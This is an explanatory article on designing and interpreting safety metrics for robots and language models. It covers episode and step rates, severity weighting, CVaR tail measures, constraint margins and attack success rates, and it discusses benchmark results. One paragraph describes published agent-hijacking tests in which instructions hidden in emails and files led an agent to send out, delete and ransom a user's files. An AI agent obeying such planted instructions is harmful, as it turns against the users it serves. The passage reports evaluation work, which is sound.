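# What a safety metric should count, and what per-episode success rates hide

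## What goes into a safety metric

A safety metric is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, an automated system breaks its safety rules. Engineers compute safety metrics for robots, self-driving cars and language models, usually by running the system through many trials and recording what goes wrong. An episode is one run of a task, from the start to the finish or a timeout (robotics papers also call this a "rollout"). A step is one decision within the episode, such as a motor command or a call to a software tool, and a violation is an event that breaks a stated safety rule. A common metric is the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is usually what "2% of runs were unsafe" means.

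People who decide whether to deploy a system mostly want to compare it with others. Suppose a warehouse operator wants to know which of two robots, System A or System B, is safer, and has a test report on each covering 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) System A broke a rule in 100 episodes, for one step each time, and each of those episodes did minor harm, which the operator scores as 1. System B broke a rule in only 10 episodes, but it stayed in violation for 50 steps in each. In nine of those episodes, the harm over the whole episode was also 1, and in the tenth it was 500.

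| Measure | System A | System B | Better figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 10% | 1% | B |
| Steps in violation | 0.1% | 0.5% | A |
| Mean harm per episode | 0.1 | 0.509 | A |
| Mean harm in the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 50.9 | A |
| Harm in the worst single episode | 1 | 500 | A |

All five rows are calculated correctly from the same logs. The vendor of B can quote the top row in its favor, and the vendor of A can quote any of the others. The rows differ because compiling a safety metric involves four choices: which events to count, what to divide the count by, how much weight to give each event, and how to combine the results into one number.

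### The four choices

A safety metric needs a definition of what counts as unsafe, which for a robot arm is often a threshold. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety checks for robot arms that follow plain-language instructions, sets the limit for contact force at 200 newtons. An episode that peaks at 201 newtons and one that peaks at 500 each add one to the count of unsafe episodes. A language model's text has no physical force to measure, so a judge (a person, a program or another language model) reads the output and decides whether it broke the rule.

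Papers can also use the same name for different events. Two 2026 papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward and penalty, both report a "violation rate". In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), an episode counts as violating if it ever incurs a positive penalty. The metrics in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) use a limit on an episode's total cost, and the size of a violation is the amount above that limit. The choice between these conventions reverses the order of the two warehouse robots if each violating step adds one unit of cost and the limit is 25. If any penalty counts, A violates in 10% of its episodes and B in 1%. If only a total above 25 counts, A never violates, because none of its episodes has a cost above 1, while B's rate stays at 1%, because its ten bad episodes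 each have a cost of 50.

A count means little until the tester divides it by a measure of exposure, which may be episodes, steps, miles, hours, messages or users. Aviation uses hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At that rate a ten-hour flight carries five times the risk of a two-hour one, a difference that a per-flight figure would not show. The denominator can also be the number of opportunities for a violation. A robot arm that stalls before it reaches the cup cannot drop it, so *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, divides violations by the number of times a rule applied.

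The third choice is how much weight to give each event. This often goes unstated, and then every event counts equally, which can hide differences in harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks on a software agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The testers hid instructions in data the agent would read, such as emails and files, to try to make it carry out five tasks for an attacker. They succeeded 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The 57% average gives both tasks the same weight. CAISI staff advise also looking at the results for each task and considering the impact of a successful attack.

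A safety metric also needs a way to combine results. A tester can take the mean over all episodes, the worst single episode, the mean over some worst fraction, or whether anything went wrong at least once. The last measure is of little use when the test is large. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, so a buyer using this measure would rate all 13 the same, even though they differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

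Most published safety figures belong to one of five families, which settle these choices in different ways.

### Rates per episode and per step

The episode violation rate is the simplest:

episode violation rate = (episodes with at least one violation) ÷ (all episodes)

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on robots driven by language models, lists the per-episode rate first among its safety metrics. The rate is easy to explain and needs no harm scores, but once an episode has one violation, further violations don't change the rate. Huang and colleagues point out that one brief lapse therefore counts the same as sustained or repeated violation. This favors System B, whose 50 violating steps per bad episode count no more than System A's one.

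The per-step rate restores the duration:

per-step rate = (steps in violation) ÷ (all steps)

Each robot took 100,000 steps. A was in violation for 100 of them and B for 500, which gives the 0.1% and 0.5% in the table. A per-step figure can change a lot depending on how the tester counts a violation that lasts several steps. If each of B's 50-step lapses was a single long contact with a shelf, then B had 10 collisions to A's 100, and counting collisions makes B look ten times better per step instead of five times worse. Li and colleagues report collision events per timestep, whereas Huang and colleagues count the timesteps the robot spends in an unsafe state. Anyone comparing two "per-step" figures has to check which of these each one counts.

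The order of averaging also matters. Both of those papers compute the share of steps in violation within each episode, then average over episodes, so a short episode weighs as much as a long one. If one episode has 5 of its 10 steps in violation and another has none in 990, the average of the two shares is 25%, while pooling all 1,000 steps gives 0.5%. The two methods agree for A and B because all the episodes are equally long, but episodes in real tasks seldom are. A robot that fails quickly can look much worse when shares are averaged over episodes than when steps are pooled.

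### Cost, severity and the worst episodes

Neither rate distinguishes a scuffed box from a broken wrist. Cost-based metrics do this by charging a number for unsafe behaviour at each step. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, write the charge as c(s, a), a function of the state s that the robot is in and the action a that it takes. The charges add up over an episode, and the tester averages the totals:

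mean cost = (sum of c(s, a) over all steps of all episodes) ÷ (number of episodes)

If c is 1 for every violating step and 0 otherwise, the cost per episode is just the per-step violation rate multiplied by the episode's length. It adds information once c includes a severity weight, which makes worse violations count for more. With the operator's harm scores as weights, A's total cost is 100 and B's is 9 + 500 = 509, or 0.1 and 0.509 per episode.

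It helps to split the mean into two parts:

mean harm = (chance of a violation) × (mean harm when there is one)

The violation rate times the average severity is 10% × 1 for A and 1% × 50.9 for B. B violates less often, but its violations are far worse on average. Rabanser and colleagues, who study software agents built on language models, define their safety score as 1 minus the same product.

Choosing the weights is the hard part. B has the worse mean harm only because the operator scored its one grave episode at 500. If that episode were as bad as 91 minor ones, both robots would total 100, and at any lower score B would have the lower mean. The choice of scale can settle the ranking before anyone looks at the data. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If the minor harms count as low and the grave one as high, the safety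 scores are 0.975 for A and about 0.997 for B. Higher is safer, so B now ranks first, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. That may be reasonable for customer-service errors, but it is a poor scale if the high category includes deaths.

A mean also lets many quiet episodes dilute a terrible one. For this reason Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average altogether; their worry is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A more direct remedy is to average only over the bad end. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes. To compute it, sort the N episode costs from worst to best, call them C₁, C₂ and so on, and choose a fraction α:

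CVaR = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ) ÷ k, where k = α × N

With 1,000 episodes and α = 1%, k is 10. A's ten worst episodes each have a harm of 1, so its CVaR is 1. B's ten worst are its ten violating episodes, which have a total harm of 509, so its CVaR is 50.9. A CVaR figure is incomplete without its α, because the value depends heavily on it. At α = 0.1%, B's CVaR is the harm of its single worst episode, 500. At 10% it is 5.09, and at 100% it is the ordinary mean.

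The measure comes from finance, where Acerbi and Tasche (2001) argued for it in *Expected Shortfall*, under that name. They objected to value at risk, then the banks' standard measure, which is the smallest loss among the worst α of cases. It doesn't take into account how serious the losses beyond that threshold are. For both warehouse robots, the tenth-worst episode has a harm of 1, so their value at risk at the 1% level is the same, and B's harm of 500 does not affect it.

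Some authors name the level after the fraction of outcomes they leave out, so in *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015), an account of the theory, the worst 1% corresponds to a level of 0.99. Also, k may not be a whole number. For example, the worst 0.15% of 1,000 episodes is 1.5 episodes. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev handle this with a weighted average. For B, the worst episode counts in full and the next one counts half, which gives (500 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 334.

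### Constraint margin

All the metrics so far read zero for a system that never breaks a rule. Where a rule is a physical limit, the tester can also measure how close the system came. The constraint margin is the distance between the system's state and the limit, in newtons, millimetres or degrees, at the worst moment of the episode:

margin = smallest value of (limit − reading) over all steps

This formula applies to an upper limit, such as a maximum force; for a lower limit, such as a minimum clearance, the order of subtraction is reversed. A negative margin means the system broke the rule, and its size shows by how much. Fan and colleagues compute their safety verdicts from such margins, using the worst step to represent the whole episode. Under their 200-newton limit, a contact of 201 newtons has a margin of −1 and a contact of 500 newtons has a margin of −300, so the margins distinguish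 two cases that looked the same in the count.

Suppose two more robots, C and D, each finish 1,000 episodes without exceeding the 200-newton limit. C's contact force peaks at 120 newtons in a typical episode and D's at 198. Both have a violation rate, cost and CVaR of zero, but C typically has 80 newtons to spare and D has 2. If the real gripper presses 3 newtons harder than the one in the test, D will exceed the limit in most episodes and C will still stay under it. Such errors are quite likely. Fan and colleagues caution that simulated contact forces may be inaccurate, partly because their simulator smooths out brief impacts.

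A margin records only the worst step, so a violation that lasts one step gets the same number as one of the same depth that lasts fifty. Margins in different units also can't be added directly, since it's not obvious whether 5 newtons over a limit is worse than 5 millimetres over. Fan and colleagues put them on one scale by dividing the depth of each violation by a fixed amount and capping the result at 1. For force, that amount is the difference between the 200-newton limit and a "severe" mark at 400. A contact of 201 newtons then scores 0.005, while contacts of 500 and 4,000 newtons both score 1. Margins also require a way to measure distance from the limit, which most rules about what a chatbot may write do not provide.

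### Attack success rate, and one chance taken many times

Tests of language models often involve an opponent. The tester tries to talk the model into a forbidden answer, or plants instructions for an agent to find, and reports an attack success rate (ASR). The name suggests a share of attacks, and Li and colleagues define it that way, as successful attempts over all attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the published figures are really shares of goals, where a goal is one forbidden thing that the attacker wants, such as a guide to building a phishing website. Each goal may get many tries, and the number of tries is the attempt budget, K:

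ASR with budget K = (goals on which at least one of K attempts succeeded) ÷ (all goals)

The failure rate per attempt can differ widely from the failure rate per goal, which is the share of goals with at least one failure. Suppose the 1,000 episodes for each of A and B consist of ten attempts at each of 100 attack goals. A fails on 10% of attempts and B on 1%. A's failure rate per goal could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on whether its 100 failures are concentrated on ten goals or spread across all 100. B's could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

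This ASR has the same structure as the episode violation rate. Both ask whether something happened at least once, over K attempts in one case and over the steps of an episode in the other. A short piece of probability connects the single try to the whole series. Let p be the chance of a violation on one try. The chance of getting through that try cleanly is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance of getting through n of them cleanly is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one violation:

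chance of at least one violation in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Small chances grow quickly with repetition under this formula. Chouldechova and colleagues take an attack that works on 1% of tries and repeat it 392 times, the number of answers sampled per goal in one study they examine. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. By the same formula, keeping the chance of any violation in a 100-step task below 1% requires keeping the chance at each step below about 0.01%.

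The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the same for each. Warehouse robot A's per-step violation rate is 0.1%, so over 100 steps the formula gives 9.5%, close to the 10% of episodes in which A actually committed a violation. Robot B's per-step rate is 0.5%, for which the formula gives 39%, but only 1% of B's episodes contained a violation. B's violations come in runs of 50, so after one violation, the next step is very likely to be a violation too, and the tries are far from independent. Without independence, we know only that the chance of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the chances at each try, which is 50% for B.

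The assumption that p is always the same also fails in practice, because some prompts are much easier to exploit than others and the risk can rise or fall during a long task. When CAISI tried each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With a single p of 57%, it would have risen to practically 100%.

### Which system to deploy

The right unit depends on the decision. If any violation stops the conveyor belt and requires a technician, the operator pays for each episode with a violation, so B costs a tenth as much as A. If harm builds up over time, as when a hot tool is held against plastic, the number of steps in violation is the better measure. An insurer that covers thousands of such robots and can absorb a single bad loss would price them on mean harm. Someone who owns one robot and would be ruined by a harm of 500 should care mainly about the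 worst episodes and how many more episodes the robot will run. B did grave harm once in 1,000 episodes. If that is its true rate, then by the formula above, the chance of at least one such event is 9.5% over the next 100 episodes and 63% over the next 1,000.

Whether a success rate is acceptable also depends on whether a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when someone checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

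The case against B on harm rests on one episode out of 1,000. If that episode had gone cleanly, B's mean harm would be 0.009 against A's 0.1, and its worst 1% would average 0.9 against A's 1. B would then be ahead on every row of the table except the steps in violation and the worst single episode, where the two would tie. Measures of the worst outcomes use the fewest data, so a single event, or its absence, changes them most. A's figures are uncertain too, since having no grave events in 1,000 episodes does not mean its chance of one is zero.

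## Simulated navigation: average cost and the worst episodes

Researchers who train robots in simulation can log every unsafe step, so they could compute any of these metrics from the same runs. Most report the average cost per episode. Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses that OpenAI released in 2019, uses that average as its safety constraint. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box into place, while avoiding danger areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

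Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that designers should keep safety separate from the task score. With a single score, they have to guess how many points to deduct for a collision. If the deduction is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues recommended a constrained Markov decision process instead, in which every step has both a reward and a separate cost. Training looks for the policy (the rule that picks the robot's actions) that earns the most reward within a cost budget d:

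maximise mean reward per episode, subject to: mean cost per episode ≤ d

In the experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost budget, d, was 25. The cost was 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Nudging a vase therefore counted the same as driving into a moving object, and doing both in one step still counted as 1. A robot that exactly met the budget had unsafe interactions in 2.5% of its steps on average.

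### The cost rate

The budget applies to a policy at one point in its training. To judge a training run as a whole, Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate:

cost rate = (sum of all costs in training) ÷ (number of training steps)

This is a per-step rate that includes early training, when the robot still makes many mistakes. Ray and colleagues expected that more robots would have to learn in the real world, where a collision does as much damage early in training as it does later. If a robot learns in a simulator before it is deployed, collisions in training harm nobody, and the behaviour of the finished policy matters more.

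They called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and gave several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, the cost rate can be compared across training runs of different lengths. It includes the cost of every unsafe step, not just the cost above the budget, because they think equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. It is also easy to check against the budget, since a mean cost of 25 in 1,000-step episodes is a cost rate of 0.025.

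Ray and colleagues also admitted that a much longer run could "average away" bad behaviour early in training, and that the cost rate doesn't distinguish steady costs from oscillating ones. A robot that alternates between episodes of cost 0 and cost 50 has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as a robot that incurs 25 in every episode. They considered the oscillating run clearly worse, but judged the cost rate a good measure on balance.

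In their own results, the ranking of two methods changes slightly with the measure used. Both methods, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, deduct a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the penalty's weight during training to hold the mean cost to the budget. The scores are averaged over 18 courses and scaled so that an unconstrained method scores 1. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget by less at the end of training (0.018 against 0.026), but PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate (0.245 against 0.265). The gaps are small, with only three training runs per course. A third method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), did much worse than both, scoring 0.593 for exceeding the budget and 0.646 for cost rate.

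### The longest run of unsafe steps

A sum of costs also doesn't show whether the unsafe steps were scattered or consecutive. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes measuring this with the expected maximum consecutive steps (EMCC). The researcher picks a part of training, such as the first third, finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, and divides it by the episode's length. EMCC is the average of the largest fraction from each batch of episodes, taken over all batches or over a selection that depends on the chosen risk level.

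Suppose two robots each spend 24 of 1,000 steps in a danger area. One clips the edge eight times, for three steps each, and the other gets stuck inside for 24 steps. Both have a cost of 24 and are within the budget, but their longest runs in the area are 0.3% and 2.4% of the episode. If the danger area is a hot surface, the robot that gets stuck will probably be damaged far more.

Measuring each part of training separately also stops good behaviour later from averaging away bad behaviour in the first third.

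EMCC doesn't count how many unsafe runs an episode has, so an episode with ten separate runs of 24 unsafe steps gets the same score as an episode with one such run. Episodes that end early are also hard to compare with full-length ones, since five unsafe steps in a row make up 0.5% of a 1,000-step episode but 50% of a ten-step one. Because each batch contributes only its largest value, bigger batches will tend to give higher figures.

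### Five algorithms and their worst episodes

The mean cost of a finished policy can hide large variation between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured this variation in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. In their example, a policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

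That example is as lopsided as possible. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can't total more than all the episodes together, and their average is at most ten times the overall mean. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, derive a general version of this limit that also allows for errors in estimating the costs. A mean budget of 25 guarantees only that the worst 10% of episodes average no more than 250.

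Training to a mean budget does not specifically prevent this. In a Lagrangian method, the penalty's weight depends on the gap between the mean cost and the budget, so a policy that incurs a cost of 30 in every episode gets the same correction as one that incurs 300 in every tenth episode and none in the rest.

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that all constrain the mean cost. They used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark with the same kinds of course as Safety Gym. A step that breaks two kinds of rule can cost 2 in their tests, but the episodes still have up to 1,000 steps and the budget is still 25. They ran each final policy through 100 new episodes, each with a new layout, and computed the CVaR over the worst 10%, which is the mean cost of the ten episodes with the highest cost. They call a policy "tail-safe" if its CVaR is also within 25. The table gives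 their results for PointGoal1, a course where a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding danger areas. The return is the total reward, so a higher return means the robot did more of its task.

| Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
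| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO has the lowest mean cost and is the only algorithm within the budget of 25, but it ranks fourth of five on the worst 10% of episodes. The other four algorithms keep the same order on both measures. None of the five would pass a rule based on the worst 10%. Even under a mean-cost rule, an operator would probably not want CPO, since it achieves about a ninth of the return of the best three, so a robot can do very little of its job and still have some very unsafe episodes.

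With only three or four training runs per algorithm, and each run's tail cost averaged over only ten episodes, the difference between CPO's 139 and FOCOPS's 134 is too small to support a ranking. Other differences are harder to dismiss. The average cost of CPO's worst episodes is seven times its overall mean. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS have nearly equal mean costs, at 55 and 52, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is about 70% higher for PPO-Lagrangian than for FOCOPS.

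Tetteh and Fleming report two algorithms on each of the two harder tasks, and in both cases the algorithm with the lower mean cost has the higher cost in its worst episodes. On PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 51 and a worst-10% cost of 455, while TRPO-Lagrangian has a mean of 87 and a worst-10% cost of 350. But the SAC-Lagrangian figures come from a single training run.

A later comparison in the same paper has at least three runs for every entry. It covers eight tasks and three algorithms: SAC-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from an earlier method that penalises high predicted costs. On PointGoal2 the ranking reverses completely:

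| Algorithm on PointGoal2 | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55 | 475 |
| OQ-SAC | 58 | 358 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 90 | 297 |

The two measures also give different orders on three other tasks, though on two of those the tail figures that change order are almost equal. The measures give the same order on the remaining four.

Other evidence suggests that the two measures usually agree about which methods are safer. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, compared seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs for each combination. By my reading of the ranks the two columns almost coincide:

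 on two tasks the order by mean cost is identical to the order by tail cost, and on the other three most methods stay where they are or swap with a neighbour. Even so, 18 of the 175 policies met the budget on average while their tail exceeded it. Hou and colleagues had replaced the benchmark's costs with their own, a small charge for vigorous movement plus an occasional spike, and they ran only 20 test episodes per policy. Their "worst 5%" is therefore a single episode.

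Keswani and colleagues train for the worst episodes by adjusting their penalty according to the CVaR of recent episodes, but their main results table gives mean cost, which doesn't show whether the worst episodes improved.

### Attempts to bring the tail within budget

Tetteh and Fleming next examined whether stronger constraints could fix the worst episodes without making the robot useless. On courses dense with hazards, they tried four approaches:

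- letting the robot pursue reward only where a learned predictor judged that it could stay safe
- telling the robot how much of its budget remained, and replacing the reward with a penalty once it had overspent
- setting the weight of the penalty by the tail of the ten most recent training episodes, instead of by the mean
- predicting a range of future costs for each action, and penalising the upper end of that range

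All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies they evaluated, including one with no constraint, was tail-safe. On PointButton1, where they tried two of the approaches, the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420.

The results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it passed in four of five runs and narrowly missed in the other, at 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, a simpler method, also became tail-safe on two tasks when Tetteh and Fleming lowered its target for the mean cost in training from 25 to 10 or 5, although they tried only one training run per setting. A low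 enough mean guarantees tail safety because of the ten-times limit. If the true mean cost is 2.5 or less, the worst 10% of episodes can't average more than 25.

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all of its test episodes on one running task and in 99.5% on another, with high returns. On PointButton1, some of its safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of its episodes were safe. They suggest this may be because the hazards lie where the task takes the robot, so a penalty that discourages violations also discourages the task. They call this only an association. Some method controlled the tail on every running task, but none did on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

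To look within navigation, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one run per policy, the table is weak evidence about the effect of hazards, and the two-hazard policy doesn't fit the general trend. The table is more useful as a warning about relying on the share of safe episodes. The two-hazard policy has the highest share, 94%, but a worse tail than the four-hazard policy, which exceeded the budget in 38 of 100 episodes. The two-hazard policy's ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162. Four of them were within the budget and together contributed at most 100, so the six unsafe episodes cost at least 177 each on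 average. The policies with four and sixteen hazards have almost the same share of safe episodes, but one tail is nearly five times the other.

Longer training might also change these results. Tetteh and Fleming trained each PointGoal1 policy for one million steps. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained theirs for ten million in *SteinGate*, and two of the five methods they tested kept about 99% of PointGoal1 episodes within a budget of 25 during the last fifth of training. The returns in those safe episodes averaged 9.8 for SteinGate, their own method, and 3.7 for the other, so the robots did at least part of the task. This makes it less likely that the course is impossible to do safely.

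The 99% share of safe episodes doesn't show that either method is tail-safe, because it leaves out how far the other 1% went over the limit. SteinGate, the method from Chemingui and colleagues, also disregards that amount. It caps each episode's cost at the budget because they consider the size of the excess secondary once a robot breaks the limit. That makes sense if the limit marks total failure, such as a battery catching fire. But if damage keeps growing beyond the limit, the worst episodes matter most, and the cap hides how bad they were.

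### When the mean is the better measure

The mean can still be a good metric. Suppose a company runs the policy from Tetteh and Fleming's example for 10,000 episodes and pays a fixed repair bill for each unit of cost. The expected total is 100,000 units, with a standard deviation of 3,000 if the episodes are independent, so the actual bill will probably be within a few percent of the expected one. A policy that incurred a cost of 10 in every episode would lead to about the same bill, and the company would have little reason to pay extra for it. Ray and colleagues' argument that equal sums carry equal risk holds well here, because the harms add up and the company can absorb any one of them.

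The mean also tends to need fewer test episodes, because it uses all of them. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives an error bound in which the number of episodes appears only multiplied by the tail fraction. For the worst 10% of 100 episodes, that product is 10. A tester who wants ten episodes in the worst 1% has to run 1,000.

This advantage shrinks when a few episodes account for most of the cost. On a box-pushing task, PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-10% cost of 204. Tetteh and Fleming give the ratio as 10.2, but it can't be more than 10, so the excess must come from rounding. Practically all of the cost therefore came from the ten worst episodes in each test, and the mean depended on those ten as heavily as the tail figure did. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) notes that the standard guarantees for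 estimating even a mean assume that extreme values are rare enough. If a grave accident happens once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of missing it, and then neither metric will include it.

The company's reasoning also assumes that its episodes are independent and that harm grows in proportion to cost. When either assumption fails, the worst episodes are a better guide than the average. If all the company's robots run the same policy and a new type of shelf confuses it, they may all have their worst episode in the same week. And a hundred unsafe steps spread over a hundred episodes might leave a few scratches, while the same hundred steps in one episode could burn through a cable.

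A tail measure is only as good as the cost it is computed from. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the "worst" episodes are the ones with the most unsafe steps, which may not be the most harmful. Tetteh and Fleming traced how costs built up within episodes and found that the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over a large part of their length. A robot that hit a person once, at full speed, and then drove on safely would have a cost of 1 for that episode, which is well within the budget and probably not among the worst 10%. To catch such an episode, the tester needs a severity weight or a physical measurement of the impact, such as the contact forces recorded in tests of robot arms.

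## Robot arms that finish the task but break safety rules

Most tests of robot arms check only the end result. If the task is to put a bottle on a shelf, the robot passes once the bottle stands there, even if the arm dented the shelf or knocked over a glass. An episode is an unsafe success if the robot completes its task but breaks a safety rule.

Fan and colleagues built SafeVLA-Bench to measure how common unsafe successes are. It tests vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and produce motor commands. Developers often compare these models on two simulated benchmarks. In LIBERO, an arm moves bowls, groceries and other objects on a tabletop. In RoboCasa-365, a robot opens drawers, presses buttons and moves food in a kitchen. Both use a binary success check, which tests only whether the robot reached the goal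 before time ran out, regardless of the path it took.

Fan and colleagues did not change the tasks or the success checks. They logged forces, positions and angles at every step and applied the safety rules afterwards, so the success rates remain comparable with published ones. They ran 18 policies on LIBERO for 800 episodes each and nine on RoboCasa for 900 episodes each. Three of the policies ran on both benchmarks.

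Three of the eight rules limit contact forces to 200 newtons. The others forbid moving an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 millimetres, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, letting a held object slip by more than 2 centimetres, overloading a joint, and letting the arm touch itself. Only some rules apply to each task. For instance, the tilt rule is off when a robot slides a wine bottle into a rack, because it can't do so without tilting the bottle.

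### From a rule to a signed number

To compute a constraint margin for each rule, Fan and colleagues wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time. Each word in the language corresponds to an arithmetic operation. "Always" takes the smallest margin over all steps, so if the force peaks at 201 newtons, even for a single step, the rule "force is always below 200 newtons" has a margin of −1. "And" takes the smallest margin over several rules, so one broken rule makes the whole episode unsafe. "If … then" is for rules that apply only some of the time, such as "if the arm is carrying the object, then its tilt is below 15 degrees". The margin of this rule at each step is the larger of the tilt limit's margin and the margin by which the "if" part is false, so a bottle that lies on its side before the arm picks it up doesn't break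 the rule.

The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the mean depth of the deepest violation in each episode, with safe episodes counted as 0. Depth runs from 0 at the rule's limit to 1 at a "severe" mark, and is capped at 1. For contact force, the severe mark is 400 newtons, so a contact of 500 newtons has a depth of 1, and one of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005.

The severe mark for moving a bystander object is 10 millimetres, so moving a salt shaker that far scores the same as a 400-newton impact. Fan and colleagues warn that the marks do not represent equal harm. Contact between the arm and itself is scored as yes or no, so every such violation has a depth of 1.

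### Success rates and safety rates

Fifteen of the 18 LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes on average, but each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its episodes. The table shows six of the 18.

| Policy on LIBERO | Success | Safe episodes | Unsafe successes (share of all episodes) | VSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 80.9% | 17.5% | 0.107 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
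| π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 0.147 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 96.4% | 81.5% | 16.8% | 0.118 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |

MolmoAct2 ranks first of the 18 policies by success and fifth by safety, but the four above it on safety lead by about a point at most, and with 800 episodes each, that could easily be chance. The ten-point safety gap between VLA-Adapter and GR00T-N1.7 is much too large to be chance. Their success rates differ by only 3.4 points, so a buyer who looked only at success would miss most of the difference.

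OpenVLA-7B has the lowest rate of unsafe successes of all 18 policies, partly because it succeeds less often. About 16% of its successes were unsafe, close to VLA-Adapter's 17%. It also broke a rule in 39% of its failed episodes, which the rate of unsafe successes leaves out. A broken glass costs the same whether or not the robot finishes the job, so the share of all episodes that were unsafe is a more useful measure for an operator who pays for damage.

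Depending on the policy, 38% to 56% of successes on RoboCasa were unsafe. Of the nine policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first by success and sixth by safety. Fan and colleagues ran the policies in two groups with different random seeds, so the two groups started from different layouts, and a small difference between them may come from the layouts.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also had the most unsafe successes, at 37.7% of its episodes, while π0 had the fewest, at 12.3%. Most of this threefold gap arises because π0 finished only about 32% of its tasks. Among successful episodes alone, the gap is much smaller, with 38% of π0's unsafe against somewhere between 41% and 48% of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's. An operator who wants as many jobs as possible done safely would prefer Xiaomi-Robotics-1, since at least 40% of its attempts ended in a safe success, against about 20% for π0.

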